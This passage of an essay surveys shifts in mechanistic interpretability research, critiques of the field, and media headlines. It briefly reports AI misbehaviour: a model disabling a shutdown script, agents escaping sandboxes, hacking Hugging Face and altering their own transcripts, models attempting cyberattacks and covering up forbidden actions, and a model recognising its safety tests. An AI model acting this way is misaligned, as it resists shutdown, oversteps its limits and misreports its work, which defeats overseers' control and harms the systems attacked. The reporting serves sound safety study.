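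The team's investigation of shutdown resistance is an example of the new approach. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a setting where it would be shut down before it finished. It could prevent the shutdown by disabling a script, and sometimes did, even after being asked to allow the shutdown. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and didn't use any interpretability tools. The reasoning suggested that the model was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. When the researchers stated in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied. The team says that work like this isn't really mechanistic interpretability, and that the label doesn't matter.

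A further reason is that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", such as those of agents working for a long time in complicated environments. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, applies this remark to an incident of July 2026, when AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, worked from about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written. METR found that the agents had altered parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Its 91-page report doesn't contain the word "interpretability". Henry thinks nobody read the model's activations partly because the tools for such an episode are young. But better tools wouldn't have been enough, because the investigators had no access to the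 model.

### Anthropic's update of December 2026

Anthropic's team announced its own change a year later, on 3 December 2026. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team had mainly aimed to understand neural networks fully by breaking them down into interpretable components and describing how the components interact to produce behaviour. Over the previous year, its priorities had "shifted substantially" towards research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards describing what models do at other levels of abstraction.

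Lindsey mostly gives reasons why safety work now needs interpretability:

- Reading a model's outputs and written reasoning may soon catch fewer problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.
- Claude and other systems have misbehaved in serious ways, including cyberattacks on real people and systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" at the time, and Lindsey considers this a natural question for interpretability.
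- Developers need to predict how training will affect a model's alignment.

The team will still do basic research on how models think and generalise. Anthropic also still says on its web page that its goal is to be able to explain the behaviour of large language models, and it describes the change as a move from mapping mechanisms to applying its methods to real models.

Changing research priorities does not retract earlier findings, so neither announcement should be read as an admission that those findings were wrong. Google DeepMind does admit to "significant tactical errors", but by this it means that it measured progress badly, not that it published false results. Its team changed direction because it had come to doubt that the old approach would succeed, while Lindsey emphasises how urgent the new work has become.

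The announcements matter more for forecasts. Someone who read "mapping the mind" in 2024 might have expected Anthropic to complete the map. Two of the field's leading teams have since made that a lower priority, so it isn't safe to assume that a complete map is coming.

### The case that the record is poor

Some critics think the change came years too late. In May 2025, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and the writer Laura Hiscott published *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They were replying to Amodei's essay from a few weeks earlier, in which he hoped for an MRI of AI.

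Hendrycks and Hiscott base their argument partly on size. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can grasp takes up perhaps a paragraph. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, they argue, a far smaller model could have done the same job. A short explanation has to leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones. They compare AI to the weather, which meteorologists predict without following individual molecules.

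The rest of the argument is historical. They list methods that caused excitement and then disappointed:

- Feature visualisations, introduced in 2015, seemed to show neurons in image classifiers that responded to things like whiskers. Many neurons turned out to respond to several unrelated things.
- Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly matter to a model's decision. They barely changed when researchers set layers of the model to random values.
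- Neurons in the language model BERT appeared to have clear meanings until researchers tried other datasets.
- In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months finding the components that Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, used for one task. The components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.
- SAEs lost to a simple baseline at detecting harmful requests.

Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent" and that the field should get fewer resources, though they don't want all of the research to stop. They prefer representation engineering, in which researchers look for patterns across many neurons and use them to control a model without first working out its circuits. Hendrycks helped develop this method, so they have a stake in it. They also argue that Amodei's MRI analogy fits their approach better than his, because a real MRI scan shows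 which regions of a brain are active but doesn't trace thoughts neuron by neuron.

The argument from size works against a complete explanation of a model, but not against an explanation of why Haiku answered "Austin", which deliberately omits most of the model. The point about rare cases is stronger, and a good reason not to base a safety guarantee on a simple account of typical behaviour.

The historical argument that interpretability's returns are close to zero goes too far. Saliency maps highlight parts of an input and were never an account of a mechanism. Some findings still held up in 2025, such as the board representation in Othello-GPT, which Melanie Mitchell and her collaborators tried and failed to disprove. Since then, Anthropic has learned things by using interpretability in its audits of new models.

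Hendrycks and Hiscott were largely right about which methods would be most useful. When Anthropic's researchers tried to stop Claude Sonnet 4.5 from recognising its safety tests, subtracting a single direction worked better than using SAEs. That method is much closer to representation engineering than to taking a network apart. A longtime sceptic, who linked to their essay in a comment, thanked Nanda for announcing DeepMind's change openly when "most people pivot quietly", but called the outcome "entirely foreseeable".

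### The case for continuing

Other researchers still want a full understanding. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* says that reports of the death of that project "have been greatly exaggerated". The essay cites progress towards circuits that are simpler and more rigorously faithful to the network, including recent work on training models with sparse circuits. It also argues that understanding a mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is really going on, a benefit that a test of immediate usefulness can miss.

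The most optimistic argument is in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, where Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire proposes that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. The best-known example was a circuit in an image model in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata, who found the circuit with Chris Olah in 2019, now says that no later part of the network reads the supposed car feature in those neurons, so the network wasn't storing it there.

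Cammarata thinks most neurons that seem to have several functions started with one and expanded from it. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron) have one main function. About 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% aren't yet understood. In a 2023 project at OpenAI, Cammarata and others found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by their most generous measure.

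If this holds up, researchers may not need SAEs or replacement models, and many of the problems with those tools would matter less. It is too early to rely on it. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on how strictly one defines a single job. Naming what each neuron responds to also doesn't explain how billions of connections combine the neurons. The title, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, is itself an overstatement because it presents the hypothesis as fact.

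One reader objected to Google DeepMind's position, arguing that asking for quick results harms basic science and citing Newton and Darwin as examples. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements. DeepMind's team writes that the objection "might be true", that its own members disagree about it, and that some researchers should follow their curiosity. But it thinks too many already do, because they enjoy that work.

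That seems a reasonable answer for a company team with particular skills and deadlines. It would be a worse policy for the whole field, because superposition, features and circuits all came from people trying to understand networks, and the pragmatic teams still use those ideas. The value of basic research doesn't excuse overstated claims, since a laboratory can defend ten years of work on a partial account of a model without claiming that the account is complete.

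### Three headlines rewritten

Accurate headlines about these releases need not be dull or much longer. Axios reported the 2024 release under the headline "Anthropic scientists map a language model's brain". A version that fits the evidence would be:

> Researchers find recognisable concepts inside Claude and change its answers by adjusting some of them

This doesn't suggest that they found all the concepts, and it includes the steering, which was the most striking part.

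For March 2025, a typical headline would be "Anthropic can now trace its AI's thoughts". The evidence supports this:

> Researchers trace some of the steps Claude takes to answer selected short prompts

"Some" allows for the computation that the graphs miss, and "selected" for the three-quarters of prompts on which they gave no satisfying insight.

The 2026 headline in Axios was "Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder". "Carved out" suggests that Claude did this on purpose, when the structure emerged in training, and "its own space" suggests a separate compartment. A better headline would be:

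> Claude answers some questions using concepts it never writes down, Anthropic finds
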